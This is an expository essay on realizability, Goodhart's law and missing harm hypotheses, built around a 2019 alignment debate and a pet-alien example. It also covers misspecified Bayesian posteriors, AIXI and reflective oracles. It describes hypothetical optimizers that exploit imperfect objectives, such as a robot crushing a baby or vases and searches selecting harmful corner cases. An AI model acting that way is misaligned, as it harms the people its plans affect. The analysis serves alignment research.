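# Realizability and missing hypotheses: would a capable reasoner think of the possibility that its plan is harmful?

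## What realizability means and how the question arose

Realizability is the assumption that the truth is among the possibilities a reasoner is considering. Many of the strongest guarantees of Bayesian decision theory, the standard mathematical account of belief and action under uncertainty, depend on this assumption. When it fails, the reasoner has left out a true possibility, which may be the one in which its plan does harm. In 2019, several people working on AI safety debated what follows from this. One of them suggested that a capable enough reasoner would find the missing possibility by deliberately trying to imagine how its plan could go wrong. The suggestion is not specific to machines, and the example given with it was of a person looking after a pet.

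### Hypotheses, probabilities and plans

In Bayesian reasoning, a hypothesis is an account of the world (or of what someone values) definite enough to assign a probability to every possible observation. The *hypothesis set* contains every hypothesis to which the reasoner gives nonzero probability. The *prior* is the reasoner's probability distribution over this set before seeing any evidence. After an observation, the reasoner applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability it assigned to that observation, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The result is the *posterior*, which serves as the prior for the next observation.

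Choosing a plan takes one more ingredient, a *utility*: a number for how good an outcome is. The *expected utility* of a plan is the average of its utilities under the various hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior probability:

EU(plan) = Σ P(hypothesis | evidence) × U(plan, hypothesis)

The rule is to take the plan with the highest expected utility.

Suppose someone keeps a pet alien that can communicate only a little about its preferences. The carer is thinking of giving it a salt bath as a treat. Both this example and the utilities below are invented.

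| | The alien likes salt | Salt kills the alien |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bath | +3 | +3 |
| Salt bath | +10 | −100 |

Every bath the carer has observed was in fresh water. Both hypotheses predict those baths equally well, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them stay where the prior put them, however many fresh-water baths the carer observes. Let *p* be the probability that salt kills. The salt bath then has an expected utility of 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*, and the ordinary bath has a utility of 3 regardless of *p*. The salt bath therefore has the higher expected utility when *p* is below 7/110, or about 6.4 percent.

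"Salt kills the alien" is a *harm hypothesis*, meaning that it fits the evidence so far and implies that the plan under consideration does serious harm. If it is true but gets no probability because the carer has never thought of it, it is also a *missing hypothesis*. (The 2019 discussion used the phrase "unrealized hypotheses".) A carer whose only idea is that the alien likes salt then has a *misspecified* hypothesis set, one with no true member. Updating by Bayes' rule cannot fix this, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero, so the carer has to think of a new hypothesis.

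### Goodhart's law

The 2019 argument started from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, rather than from missing hypotheses. The law is that an imperfect measure tends to stop tracking what is wanted once someone optimizes it. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* puts this in symbols. Someone wants to maximize U, which is unknown or impossible to compute, and maximizes a simpler proxy V instead. Optimizing V then makes it a worse guide to U. *Optimization pressure* is the usual name for how hard a search selects for plans that score highly by the reasoner's own estimate.

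Two forms of the law matter here. The first, *regressional* Goodhart, comes from random error in the planner's estimates. Suppose the estimate for each plan equals the plan's true value plus a random error, and that true values and errors have the same bell-shaped spread around zero. Plans with an estimate of 8 then have an average true value of 4, because on average half of the estimate is error. Anyone who picks the plan with the highest estimate and expects to get that value will, on average, be disappointed. A planner who knows both spreads can correct for this by halving every estimate, which is why Bayesian reasoning looks like a cure.

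*Extremal* Goodhart is worse, because the relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Suppose the alien has always seemed happier in warmer water, but every bath so far has been between 20 and 30 degrees. "Warmer is better" is a good rule in that range, but a planner that makes the water as hot as possible will boil the alien. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* makes the general point that an optimizer given an imperfectly specified objective often finds a weird or extreme solution. Such solutions are usually *off-distribution plans*, which are plans unlike those on which the reasoner has had evidence or feedback. The salt bath is also off-distribution, even though it isn't extreme, because no earlier bath provides evidence about it.

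### The exchange of 2019

In April of that year, Stuart Armstrong (2019) argued in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* that a machine that properly represents its uncertainty about human values does not have to fall into these traps. The "closest unblocked strategy" problem is a familiar difficulty with patching an AI system's goals. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that if designers penalize a bad plan X, the next-best plan may be whatever most resembles X without triggering the penalty.

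Armstrong gives the example of a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses one point for every turn it takes. With only that goal, it runs over a baby. Its designers add a penalty of 100 for running over babies, so the robot steers around the baby and crushes some vases, which people also valued. Armstrong therefore treats the baby as an example of a wider class. He has the robot learn that people typically care about one in six objects of the kinds in its way, and that they care about each of those a tenth as much as they care about a baby. The robot's best route now loses nine points for turns and runs over two unknown objects, for an expected total of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3. It does much less damage than before.

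He then supposes that people underestimate how many of the objects they value. In hindsight they would care about one in three, but they first say one in twelve, then correct this to one in nine and then one in six before stopping. The robot can infer from these corrections that the estimate is still too low and raise it to one in three by itself. With that estimate, it risks crushing only one object.

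The robot does well here partly because Armstrong gave it a hypothesis set that already included the possibility that an unfamiliar object might matter. Only the proportion was uncertain. Armstrong acknowledged that the example has a single kind of uncertainty and that real values would bring others, including some that nobody has yet thought to estimate. He also left open the possibility that some human uncertainty, which we can't currently imagine, could not be included in the machine's model at all. He still concluded that if we account for all our uncertainty well, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all."

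Abram Demski replied in June with *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019). He began by withdrawing his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning overcomes the regressional form of Goodhart's law. He described his first objection to Armstrong as a loose intuition. If a somewhat wrong utility function is unsafe to optimize hard, then a weighted average of many such functions is unsafe too, because it is also somewhat wrong. At most, the average can be optimized harder before it fails.

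The more exact objection is that the Bayesian cure depends on the prior. The planner who halves every estimate avoids disappointment only if the two spreads are as the planner believes. In general, a Bayesian's estimates have no predictable bias according to the prior, but the prior may be wrong. Demski wanted a stronger property, calibration, under which nobody can systematically correct the estimates up or down by looking at how high they are. In an example from the discussion under his post, plans that score above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner notices this and marks such plans down, even if none of its hypotheses predicted the pattern. But it has to see the pattern first. On Demski's account, calibration helps a good deal with the regressional form but doesn't solve the extremal form, because the learner has rarely seen extreme values. It also wouldn't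 help the carer, who has not yet seen a salt bath.

Few people would claim that their prior is objectively correct. Demski observed that they usually fall back on realizability, the weaker assumption that at least one hypothesis in the set is correct. He called this still problematic because a reasoner is a small part of the world it reasons about, so the world is far more complicated than any probability distribution the reasoner can explicitly use. He also addressed the natural objection that once we have quantified our uncertainty as well as we can, nothing beats maximizing expected value. He said that would be right if the true values were really drawn from the distribution in question, or if the distribution captured our subjective uncertainty exactly. A distribution that someone has actually programmed into a machine meets neither condition. At best it is good enough, and the argument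 for maximizing expected value does not specify what good enough would be.

A comment under the post, arguing Armstrong's side, agreed that realizability is needed. The commenter hoped to guarantee it by defining the right set of human preferences as the output of a specified process, so that the truth would belong to the set by definition. The set would have to be "massive enough that we're confident we didn't miss anything". Demski doubted that people strictly have a utility function for such a process to find. This doubt matters for hypotheses about values but much less for the alien, since whether salt kills the alien is an ordinary fact.

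Later writing has mostly moved towards Demski's view that the assumption is needed. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, a post by a defender of averaging over possible utility functions, accepts that the Goodhart problem will always remain if the reasoner misses some of the key variables. The *AISC team report* of 2023, by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, adds a reason to expect trouble. The best-looking actions usually lie where the designers have little data about true value, so the agent has to rely on its prior there.

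### The pet alien

The question came from a suggestion made further down the thread, in an exchange between Demski and a commenter. The commenter pictured the prior as a net with the true utility function somewhere inside it, which the AI system tightens by asking its human overseer questions. The remaining hypotheses will tend to disagree about an off-distribution plan, which makes it worth asking again before acting. The commenter also thought that this scheme didn't need strict realizability, provided that any plan that is bad under the true values is also bad under some hypothesis in the set. Demski replied that asking questions has diminishing returns. At some point the system acts with whatever uncertainty is left, and a powerful search will then look for odd corner cases in which many hypotheses give unusually high scores.

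But the commenter asked why a system of more than moderate intelligence would have ruled out every hypothesis under which the corner case is very bad. Suppose you are caring for a pet alien in good faith, and you think of a very unusual idea that would make it extremely happy if a few of your hypotheses about what it likes are right. If you were reasonably paranoid, you would stop and try to come up with a new hypothesis that fits most or all of the data you have seen, but under which your idea inadvertently kills the alien. The commenter compared this to murphyjitsu, a planning exercise from the Center for Applied Rationality. If such a hypothesis exists and is correct, but you fail to think of it and the alien dies, the commenter concluded that "you probably aren't super smart."

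The remark is informal, and its author admitted to being "a little fuzzy" about realizability, but the claim is substantial. It replaces the assumption that the hypothesis set already contains the truth with the assumption that the reasoner will add the truth when it matters. If "super smart" simply means "good at finding missing hypotheses", the conclusion is true by definition and gives the alien no reassurance. It is informative only if we can recognize capable reasoners in some other way, say by their success at science or planning, and then ask how often such reasoners find the fatal hypothesis in time. The word "probably" also matters, because a reasoner that makes very many plans is safe only if it very rarely misses such a hypothesis.

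Demski answered that he had a different case in mind, in which the system does have hypotheses that the plan is harmful, but its other hypotheses outweigh them. That is a fair reply about Goodhart's law, but it does not settle whether the search would succeed.

### Three failures

The two of them were talking about different ways to lose an alien, and there is at least one more.

The carer may never form the harm hypothesis. Then *p* is zero, the salt bath has an expected utility of 10 against 3, and the carer runs the bath without hesitation. A more imaginative carer would have saved the alien. The pet-alien comment addresses only this failure.

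Suppose instead that the carer thinks of the possibility and gives it a probability of 5 percent. The salt bath now has an expected utility of 4.5, which is still higher than 3, so the carer goes ahead knowing the risk. Imagining more possibilities of this kind will not help. Either the probability is too low, or the rule is wrong to accept a one-in-twenty chance of killing the alien for the sake of a better bath. People who agree about the probability may well disagree about the rule.

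The carer may also know that salt might be fatal, and would say so if asked, but choose the evening's bath from a list of treats without considering this. If the probability that salt is fatal is one half, the salt bath has an expected value of −45. The carer never calculates this, so the knowledge has no influence on the choice.

The alien dies in all three cases, so the outcome alone does not show which one occurred. Asking the carer beforehand to list what could go wrong would show whether a hypothesis was missing. But a good list is weak evidence that the carer will choose well, because both of the other carers could have written it.

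There are four main views on this. Some think capability is enough, because a reasoner that can devise a dangerous and unusual plan can also think of how it would do harm. Others think no level of capability guarantees this. A third view, found in Demski's reply, is that finding the hypothesis that the plan is harmful is not enough, because the other hypotheses in the set may outweigh it. Still others would prefer an agent whose safety does not depend on finding that hypothesis.

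## What goes wrong when no hypothesis in the set is true

All four views concern a reasoner whose hypothesis set may not contain the truth. Statisticians have studied this situation since the 1960s, though not with harmful plans in mind. They have found that a reasoner with only false hypotheses can predict well for a long time, but can also become almost certain of something false. Its past accuracy does little to ensure that it will correctly predict the effects of a new plan.

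### What realizability buys

Suppose that observations come independently from a fixed source, such as a coin with a constant bias, and that one hypothesis in the set describes the source exactly. Under fairly mild conditions, the posterior then concentrates on that hypothesis as observations accumulate, and in the limit puts all its probability there. Statisticians call this *posterior consistency*. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) contrasts this known result with the case where no hypothesis in the set is true.

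A related guarantee covers worlds that change over time. It goes back to a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, apply to agents that act as well as observe. Let w(h) be the prior probability of hypothesis h, and let h(x) be the probability that h gives to a sequence of observations x. The reasoner's own probability for the sequence is the weighted average:

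ξ(x) = Σ w(h) × h(x)

If the true hypothesis μ is in the set, ξ(x) is at least w(μ) × μ(x), because the other terms in the sum cannot be negative. Game theorists say that such a prior has a *grain of truth*. As long as w(μ) is above zero, however small, the reasoner's probabilities for all its future observations converge to the true ones with probability one.

A common penalty for a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. By the same inequality, the reasoner's total penalty can exceed that of the true hypothesis by at most ln(1/w(μ)). If the true hypothesis starts with a probability of one in a thousand, the excess is at most about 6.9, however long the reasoner goes on observing. That is about the total penalty for giving a probability of one half to each of ten events that were certain to happen.

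### The nearest false hypothesis

Berk dropped the assumption that the model is correct. He showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a set he called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the hypotheses, the prior and the actual distribution of the observations. It may contain several hypotheses, and he gave an example in which the posterior never stops shifting among them.

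Later work describes which hypotheses survive. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for a wide class of models that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. If P is the true distribution and Q is a hypothesis, the divergence is a sum over all possible observations x:

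D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

It is the average extra penalty per observation for forecasting with Q when P is true. It is zero if Q matches P and positive otherwise.

The posterior favours a small divergence because each observation, on average, shifts the odds a little towards the hypothesis with the smaller divergence, and these shifts add up. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, so it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log odds. The average amount added is the difference between the two divergences.

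Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 40 percent of the time and that it lands heads 80 percent of the time. Their divergences from the truth are about 0.02 and 0.22. If the reasoner starts with even odds and sees 50 heads in 100 flips, the odds in favour of 40 percent become about 640 million to one. The reasoner is now almost certain of a false hypothesis, and it can't tell from its posterior alone that the hypothesis is false.

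Now let the only hypotheses be 40 percent heads and 60 percent heads. They are equally far from the truth, so neither has an advantage on average. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 percent by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The log odds therefore follow a random walk, moving up or down by ln 1.5 at each flip. After 100 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, which gives odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, in favour of one of the two false hypotheses. A fair coin can easily produce such odds, since 55 heads and 45 tails is enough.

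More evidence makes the problem worse. After 10,000 flips, the typical difference between heads and tails is 100, and the odds are about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. But the difference follows a random walk that always returns to zero eventually, so the reasoner will forever keep switching from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other. Someone who knows that the coin is fair can make money from this. When the odds are 58 to 1 in favour of 60 percent, the reasoner will pay 58 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and will lose 8 cents on average. Once the odds have reversed, it will pay the same for a ticket on tails.

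The posterior does not always switch endlessly when the model is wrong. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which it converges to a single point. In the coin example, it keeps switching because of an exact tie between hypotheses.

Suppose a reasoner sees 10,000 flips of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time or 40 percent of the time. It can easily detect that both are false if it goes beyond Bayes' rule and checks each hypothesis's predictions against the data. The 60 percent hypothesis predicts about 6,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 49. The fair coin gives about 5,000, which is roughly 20 standard deviations too few. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal the problem because it only compares the hypotheses in the set with each other, and the 40 percent hypothesis fits just as badly.

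If the reasoner had thought of a fair coin and given that hypothesis a prior of only one in a thousand, the odds in its favour would be about 730,000 to 1 after 1,000 flips with 500 heads. Whether the prior is zero matters much more here than whether it is small.

### A large set can still miss

Having more hypotheses does not help if they all make the same mistake. *Laplace's rule of succession* comes from a set with infinitely many hypotheses, one for every possible bias of a coin, all equally likely at the start. The probability of heads on the next flip is then:

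(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

If the coin has a constant bias, the estimate converges to it. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the estimate converges to one half, which misses the pattern but predicts as well as any constant bias can.

But suppose the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with the run length doubling each time. After the run of 16 heads, the rule gives heads a probability of two thirds, but the next 32 results are tails. The rule still favours heads for the first 11 of them. By the end of the run, it gives tails a probability of about two thirds, and 64 heads follow. The estimated probability of heads swings between roughly one third and two thirds for ever, and each correction takes about twice as long as the last.

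The reasoner has infinitely many hypotheses, but none in which the coin changes its behaviour. If it had given the doubling pattern a prior of one in a thousand, 15 flips would have put the odds at about 48 to 1 in favour of the pattern. So the size of a hypothesis set is a poor guide to whether it contains the hypothesis that matters.

### Good predictions and bad decisions

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of their own environment, suggests thinking of the hypotheses as experts and of the posterior as how much the reasoner trusts each one. Even if none of the experts is right, the reasoner's total penalty can never exceed that of any expert h by more than ln(1/w(h)). With the two false hypotheses about the coin, the reasoner's total penalty never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than ln 2, about 0.7.

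Demski and Garrabrant also list what can go wrong without realizability. The posterior may oscillate forever, and probabilities may not be calibrated, as with the coin. Estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, estimates of hidden variables may also be bad, and the reasoner may be wrong about what causes what. The last two are the most worrying for someone choosing a plan, because the value of a new plan often depends on a hidden variable that has made no difference so far.

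The pet alien's reaction to salt is a variable of this kind. Divergence from the truth depends only on the observations the reasoner gets. If the carer has only seen the alien bathe in fresh water, the hypothesis "the alien likes salt" has zero divergence from the truth, even if salt is fatal. The carer could run the kind of check that revealed the problem with the coin hypotheses and would find nothing wrong. The carer would then have no reason to look for a missing hypothesis, and updating cannot supply one.

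Realizability alone does not prevent harm. The convergence theorem covers only what the agent will observe if it continues to act as it does, so it does not guarantee that a carer who never uses salt will learn to predict its effects. Suppose the carer gives the fatal hypothesis a probability of 5 percent and runs the salt bath anyway. The alien's death adds ln 20, about 3, to the carer's prediction penalty, which is exactly the maximum under the bound. Every other forecast the carer ever makes might be perfect. The bound limits the carer's total surprise, but it does not rule out a single fatal one. Other bounds limit the probability of harm itself, but they assume realizability.

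### A set that contains every computable world

One remedy is to make the hypothesis set so large that it very likely contains the truth. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is close to the limit of this approach. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could produce. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler environments are more probable. This weighting is called the *Solomonoff prior*, and AIXI takes the actions with the highest expected reward under it.

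Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, whether or not the world is computable. But the known guarantees about its actions all assume realizability. If the environment is drawn at random from the Solomonoff prior, AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward, but this is true almost by definition. A stronger result applies to a modified agent that uses *Thompson sampling*, which means it picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then picks again. This agent's performance approaches the optimum in any environment that a program with access to random numbers could generate.

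The optimum here is the best reward still available after everything that has happened so far. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition in which an agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected reward approaches that optimum. A carer who followed this method would very likely pick "the alien likes salt" sooner or later and run the bath. If the salt killed the alien, the carer would still count as asymptotically optimal, because the definition considers only the reward available after the death.

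### An agent inside its world

AIXI can consider every computable environment only because it is not computable itself. Demski and Garrabrant worry less that the real world might be uncomputable than that AIXI defines rationality using an agent much bigger than its environment. They compare two characters. Alexei plays a video game from the outside and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an exact model of it, let alone all the alternatives. The world also contains Emmy, so an exact model of it would have to include an exact model of her, which would be as big as she is.

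Self-reference is a separate difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and make sure that the road does not follow it. No map can be accurate, however large, because drawing it changes the road. The same problem arises in rock-paper-scissors when both players are trying to win and each can predict the other better than chance.

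Adding the missing hypothesis may not solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues describe two players who each have a set of hypotheses about the other's strategy. The first player's best strategy may be missing from the second player's set. If the second player adds it, the second player's own best strategy may change to one that the first player has not considered. If the first player then adds that strategy, the first player's best strategy may change too, leaving the second player's set incomplete again. To avoid this cycle, the players need sets that already contain the best strategies based on those sets. Ordinary AIXI does not have such a set because its hypotheses do not include an environment that contains another AIXI, so the guarantee of convergence does not apply there.

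Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried the most direct repair, having an AIXI-like agent treat its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. Because the agent's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, the process that generates its history is still missing from its hypothesis set. They tested this on an environment that returns whatever bit the agent has just chosen. For some sequences of actions, the agent's probability that the next bit will match its action does not converge to one, even though every bit so far has matched.

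This shows that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. The sequences are uncomputable and come from an imagined adversary, and Wyeth and Hutter note that the agent might never choose such actions itself. They also prove that the agent can learn any deterministic environment if it rescales its probabilities to add up to one. It is an open question whether this extends to environments with randomness.

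### What can be rescued

A common reply to the argument from size is that a description can be shorter than the thing it describes. A *quine* is a program that prints its own source code, so a finite object can contain a complete description of itself without an endless series of models inside models. Emmy could in principle store a compressed description of the whole world. The description would leave out the part of her memory that holds it and include an instruction for filling that gap. This works only if the world is regular enough to compress. No scheme can compress every possible world, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements of 100 bits and only 2⁵⁰ of 50 bits.

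The reply refutes the claim that an agent can never contain a true model of a world that includes it. Demski and Garrabrant themselves allow that an agent smaller than the world might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions. But such an agent could work out their consequences only very roughly, whereas an ideal Bayesian knows everything that its hypotheses imply. A carer's hypothesis set might include a correct theory of the alien's biochemistry, which implies that salt is fatal, but the theory doesn't protect the alien if the carer never derives this.

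A similar problem arises in reasoning about mathematics. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a computable prior over mathematical claims contains no correct hypothesis. If a reasoner simply updates on each new proof, its beliefs swing wildly instead of approaching sensible estimates.

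Another reply is that hypotheses only have to be approximately true. Everyone uses simplified models, and a reasoner could assign a probability to a hypothesis being part of the truth without being able to state the rest. This seems right, and it greatly weakens the argument from size as far as harmful plans are concerned, because a hypothesis set that lacks the whole truth may still include some warnings. The carer needs little mental capacity to consider that salt might kill the alien, and does not need a complete model of the universe, or even of the alien.

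A hypothesis can predict the data almost as well as the truth would and still be wrong about the plan. Suppose the carer has two theories of the alien. A detailed theory assigns 90 percent probability to the mood that the alien actually shows after each bath, and implies that salt is a treat. A cruder theory assigns 80 percent and implies that salt is fatal. Each fresh-water bath multiplies the odds in favour of the detailed theory by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If the carer starts with even odds, after 50 baths they are about 360 to 1, and the probability that salt is fatal has dropped from one half to less than 0.3 percent, even though none of the baths involved salt.

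The mistake comes from tying the question of salt to the question of mood. The carer would avoid it by also considering a hypothesis that combines the detailed theory with the claim that salt is fatal. Partial hypotheses, which give probabilities to only some observations, are a natural way to keep such questions apart, but Bayes' rule needs each hypothesis to give a probability to every observation. Infra-Bayesianism, which allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions, is one attempt to deal with this.

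The most technical reply addresses self-reference directly. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that can answer questions no ordinary program can. A *reflective oracle*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the same oracle. Each question asks whether the probability that a program outputs 1 is greater than some number p, and the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

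Wyeth and colleagues use this device to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for players with any reasonable prior over the set. This solves the "grain of truth problem" that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. It also repairs a 2016 solution that did not fully address Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem. If Bayesian players in a known repeated game use such priors, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A similar result holds for players who use Thompson sampling in an unknown game, even if they do not initially know that other players exist.

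Earlier impossibility theorems seemed to rule this out, but the construction avoids them. One, by John Nachbar, assumes that every randomizing strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart, also in the set, that takes only actions the randomizing strategy is reasonably likely to take. The new set contains a strategy with no such counterpart. It goes through a list of all programs and, at each step, does the opposite of what the next program on the list would do. Every deterministic program is on the list, so each one at some step takes an action that this strategy never takes. In another theorem, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, each reward includes a small random amount, so players are almost never exactly indifferent between two actions and have no reason to randomize. The new construction does not allow arbitrary perturbations of this kind, and the oracle can make the values of two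 actions exactly equal.

Meulemans and colleagues extend the approach to agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent. They also prove that an alternative to the oracle exists, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

These results show that self-reference alone does not make realizability impossible, but they are much less informative about agents of limited size. Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers, but nobody can tell at any given stage how close the guesses are. Wyeth and Hutter regard the assumption of unlimited computing power as the main serious limitation of AIXI with a reflective oracle. All the players must also share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify, though they suggest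 it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

Even a carer with unlimited computing power and a grain of truth in its prior could kill the alien. A prior over all computable worlds gives "salt kills the alien" some positive probability, but the carer avoids the salt bath only if that probability is at least 6.4 percent. Suppose only two hypotheses are left, and "salt kills the alien" takes four more bits to describe than "the alien likes salt". The prior then makes the fatal hypothesis one-sixteenth as probable as the other, which gives it a probability of about 5.9 percent. Fresh-water baths will never change that figure, so the carer runs the salt bath.

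## The view that a capable reasoner would think of the harm

People who think capability is enough expect a reasoner to start with a modest set of hypotheses and add to it when a plan requires it, so their view does not need a prior that covers every computable world. The carer only has to ask, before running this bath, how the bath could kill the alien.

### The argument from the pet alien

The pet-alien comment of 2019 amounts to the following argument:

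1. Forming hypotheses that fit the evidence is part of intelligence, so a very capable reasoner is very good at it.
2. A cautious reasoner uses this skill on its own unusual plans. Before acting, it tries to construct a harm hypothesis.
3. If there is a true harm hypothesis and a cautious reasoner fails to construct it, the reasoner is not very good at forming hypotheses, and so not very capable.
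4. A reasoner that is both cautious and very capable will therefore probably find the true harm hypothesis, if there is one, before it acts.

This argument is better than it may seem, because the search is narrow. The carer already knows the plan (a salt bath), the outcome to be explained (a dead alien) and the evidence the explanation must fit (the alien has thrived in fresh water). The carer only has to think of a link between them, such as salt being poisonous to the alien.

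Inventing a plan and imagining its failure also draw on much the same knowledge. To suspect that salt would delight the alien, the carer must have thought about what salt might do to a creature that has never met it, and that could easily lead to the thought that salt might poison it. A more capable reasoner will come up with stranger plans, but it should also be better at seeing how they could go wrong. The commenter hoped for a system that gets safer as it improves its own reasoning, and cared little for statistical guarantees because all the ones they knew of rested on unreasonable or impractical assumptions. Demski agreed that such guarantees are often impractical, but he still wanted some strong argument that the system would have the properties that matter.

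Once the reasoner has thought of a danger, avoiding it may take very little effort. Demski had raised the problem of *siren worlds*, possible futures that look wonderful to the person judging them but hide something terrible. The commenter replied that a system with a decent probability on "suffering is very bad" would prefer the same world without the hidden suffering. Similarly, a carer who thinks salt water might poison the alien can test it on one claw before filling the bath.

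The argument also assumes that the reasoner is cautious, which intelligence does not guarantee. A brilliant carer may never look for trouble, and the comment covers this with the words "reasonably paranoid". Anyone who relies on the argument has to make sure that the reasoner is cautious as well as capable.

### The veto condition

The commenter asked for less than realizability: at least one hypothesis in the set must reject each plan that the true values reject. To write this *veto condition* in symbols, let U be the true values, and let rejecting a plan mean rating it below some threshold t:

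for every plan a: if U(a) < t, then h(a) < t for at least one hypothesis h in the set

If U is in the set, the condition holds automatically, so realizability implies it, but the condition can also hold when U is not in the set. Suppose that salt and very hot water would each kill the alien. The carer has two hypotheses, that salt kills the alien but it loves heat, and that heat kills the alien but it loves salt. Both hypotheses are false, but each of the deadly baths is deadly according to one of them. A hypothesis can also be right that a plan is harmful but wrong about why. A carer who thinks that salt would burn the alien's skin, when it would actually stop its breathing, still has a reason not to use it. Demski thought that someone could perhaps turn this idea into a formal argument.

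But a useless hypothesis set can also satisfy the condition, for example one that includes "every plan kills the alien". Requiring hypotheses to fit the evidence doesn't help, because "the alien will die in its fifty-first fresh-water bath" fits fifty safe baths perfectly. A carer who heeds every such hypothesis will never bathe the alien again. The set therefore also must not rule out every good plan, so the carer must judge which harm hypotheses are plausible enough to count. That judgement depends on the prior, so the carer still has to get the prior roughly right even with the veto condition.

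Read literally, the condition covers every plan that anyone could describe, so any plan acceptable under all the hypotheses must really be acceptable. This requires a great deal of knowledge about plans that the carer will never consider. For safety, the condition only has to hold for the plan that the carer carries out, but nobody can say in advance which plan that will be, because it depends on the vetoes. If some hypothesis rules out the salt bath, the carer turns to the next most attractive treat, and the condition has to hold for that one as well.

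An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the carer considers 1,000 treats, of which 100 are deadly, and has a 99 percent chance of rejecting each deadly one, independently of the others. On average, one deadly treat gets through. If the carer picks at random from the roughly 900 treats left, the alien's risk of death is about 0.1 percent. But suppose all the deadly treats look better than the harmless ones, and the carer picks the best-looking treat left. The alien then dies if any deadly treat gets through, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

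The assumption that every deadly treat looks better than every harmless one is extreme. But Demski points out that a hard search selects for odd corner cases, which gives some reason to expect a pattern of this kind. A reasoner that searches harder therefore needs better vetoes.

### Knowing what one does not know

A carer might also hold back simply because salt is new, without having thought of any specific danger. The commenter called this calibration, meaning knowing what you know, and gave an online quiz as an example. Every answer the commenter had marked as extremely confident was right, as were 66 percent of those marked as slightly confident. An AI system with this ability would recognize that it had never met anything like the present case, so it would make its estimates very vague and put a high value on hearing from its overseer.

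Demski compared this to a "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learner, which declines to predict when it lacks the evidence to settle the matter. A KWIK learner would refuse to predict the result of a salt bath. Calibration in Demski's sense is different, because it corrects only errors that the learner has already had a chance to notice.

Deciding what counts as new is difficult. Every bath differs from all earlier ones in some way, if only the date, so a carer who refuses to predict whenever anything is different can do nothing. The carer already needs a rough idea of how salt could make a difference to see that it matters and the date does not.

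The commenter suggested a more forgiving version, in which the reasoner assumes that an unfamiliar plan is about as good as the average unfamiliar plan and needs a fair amount of evidence to think otherwise. Suppose the average unfamiliar treat is worth −20, the carer's own estimate for the salt bath is +10, and the carer gives the average nine times as much weight as the estimate. The corrected value is −17, so the carer gives the alien its ordinary bath. But if the carer believes that unfamiliar treats are worth +5 on average, the corrected value is 5.5, which is higher than the ordinary bath's 3, so the carer runs the salt bath. Past experiments with new treats are some guide to the average if they were dangerous in similar ways.

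### Asking before acting

The commenter's main safeguard was to ask the overseer whenever even one plausible hypothesis strongly objects to a plan. Ordinary decision theory supports this. Take the carer who gives "salt kills the alien" a probability of 5 percent, for whom the salt bath has an expected utility of 4.5. Suppose that the alien can say truthfully whether salt is safe. A carer who asks first will run the salt bath with probability 95 percent, for a utility of 10, and otherwise the ordinary bath, for a utility of 3. Asking therefore raises the expected utility from 4.5 to 9.65. Maximizing expected utility would lead this carer to risk the alien's life if it couldn't ask, but leads it to ask first when it can.

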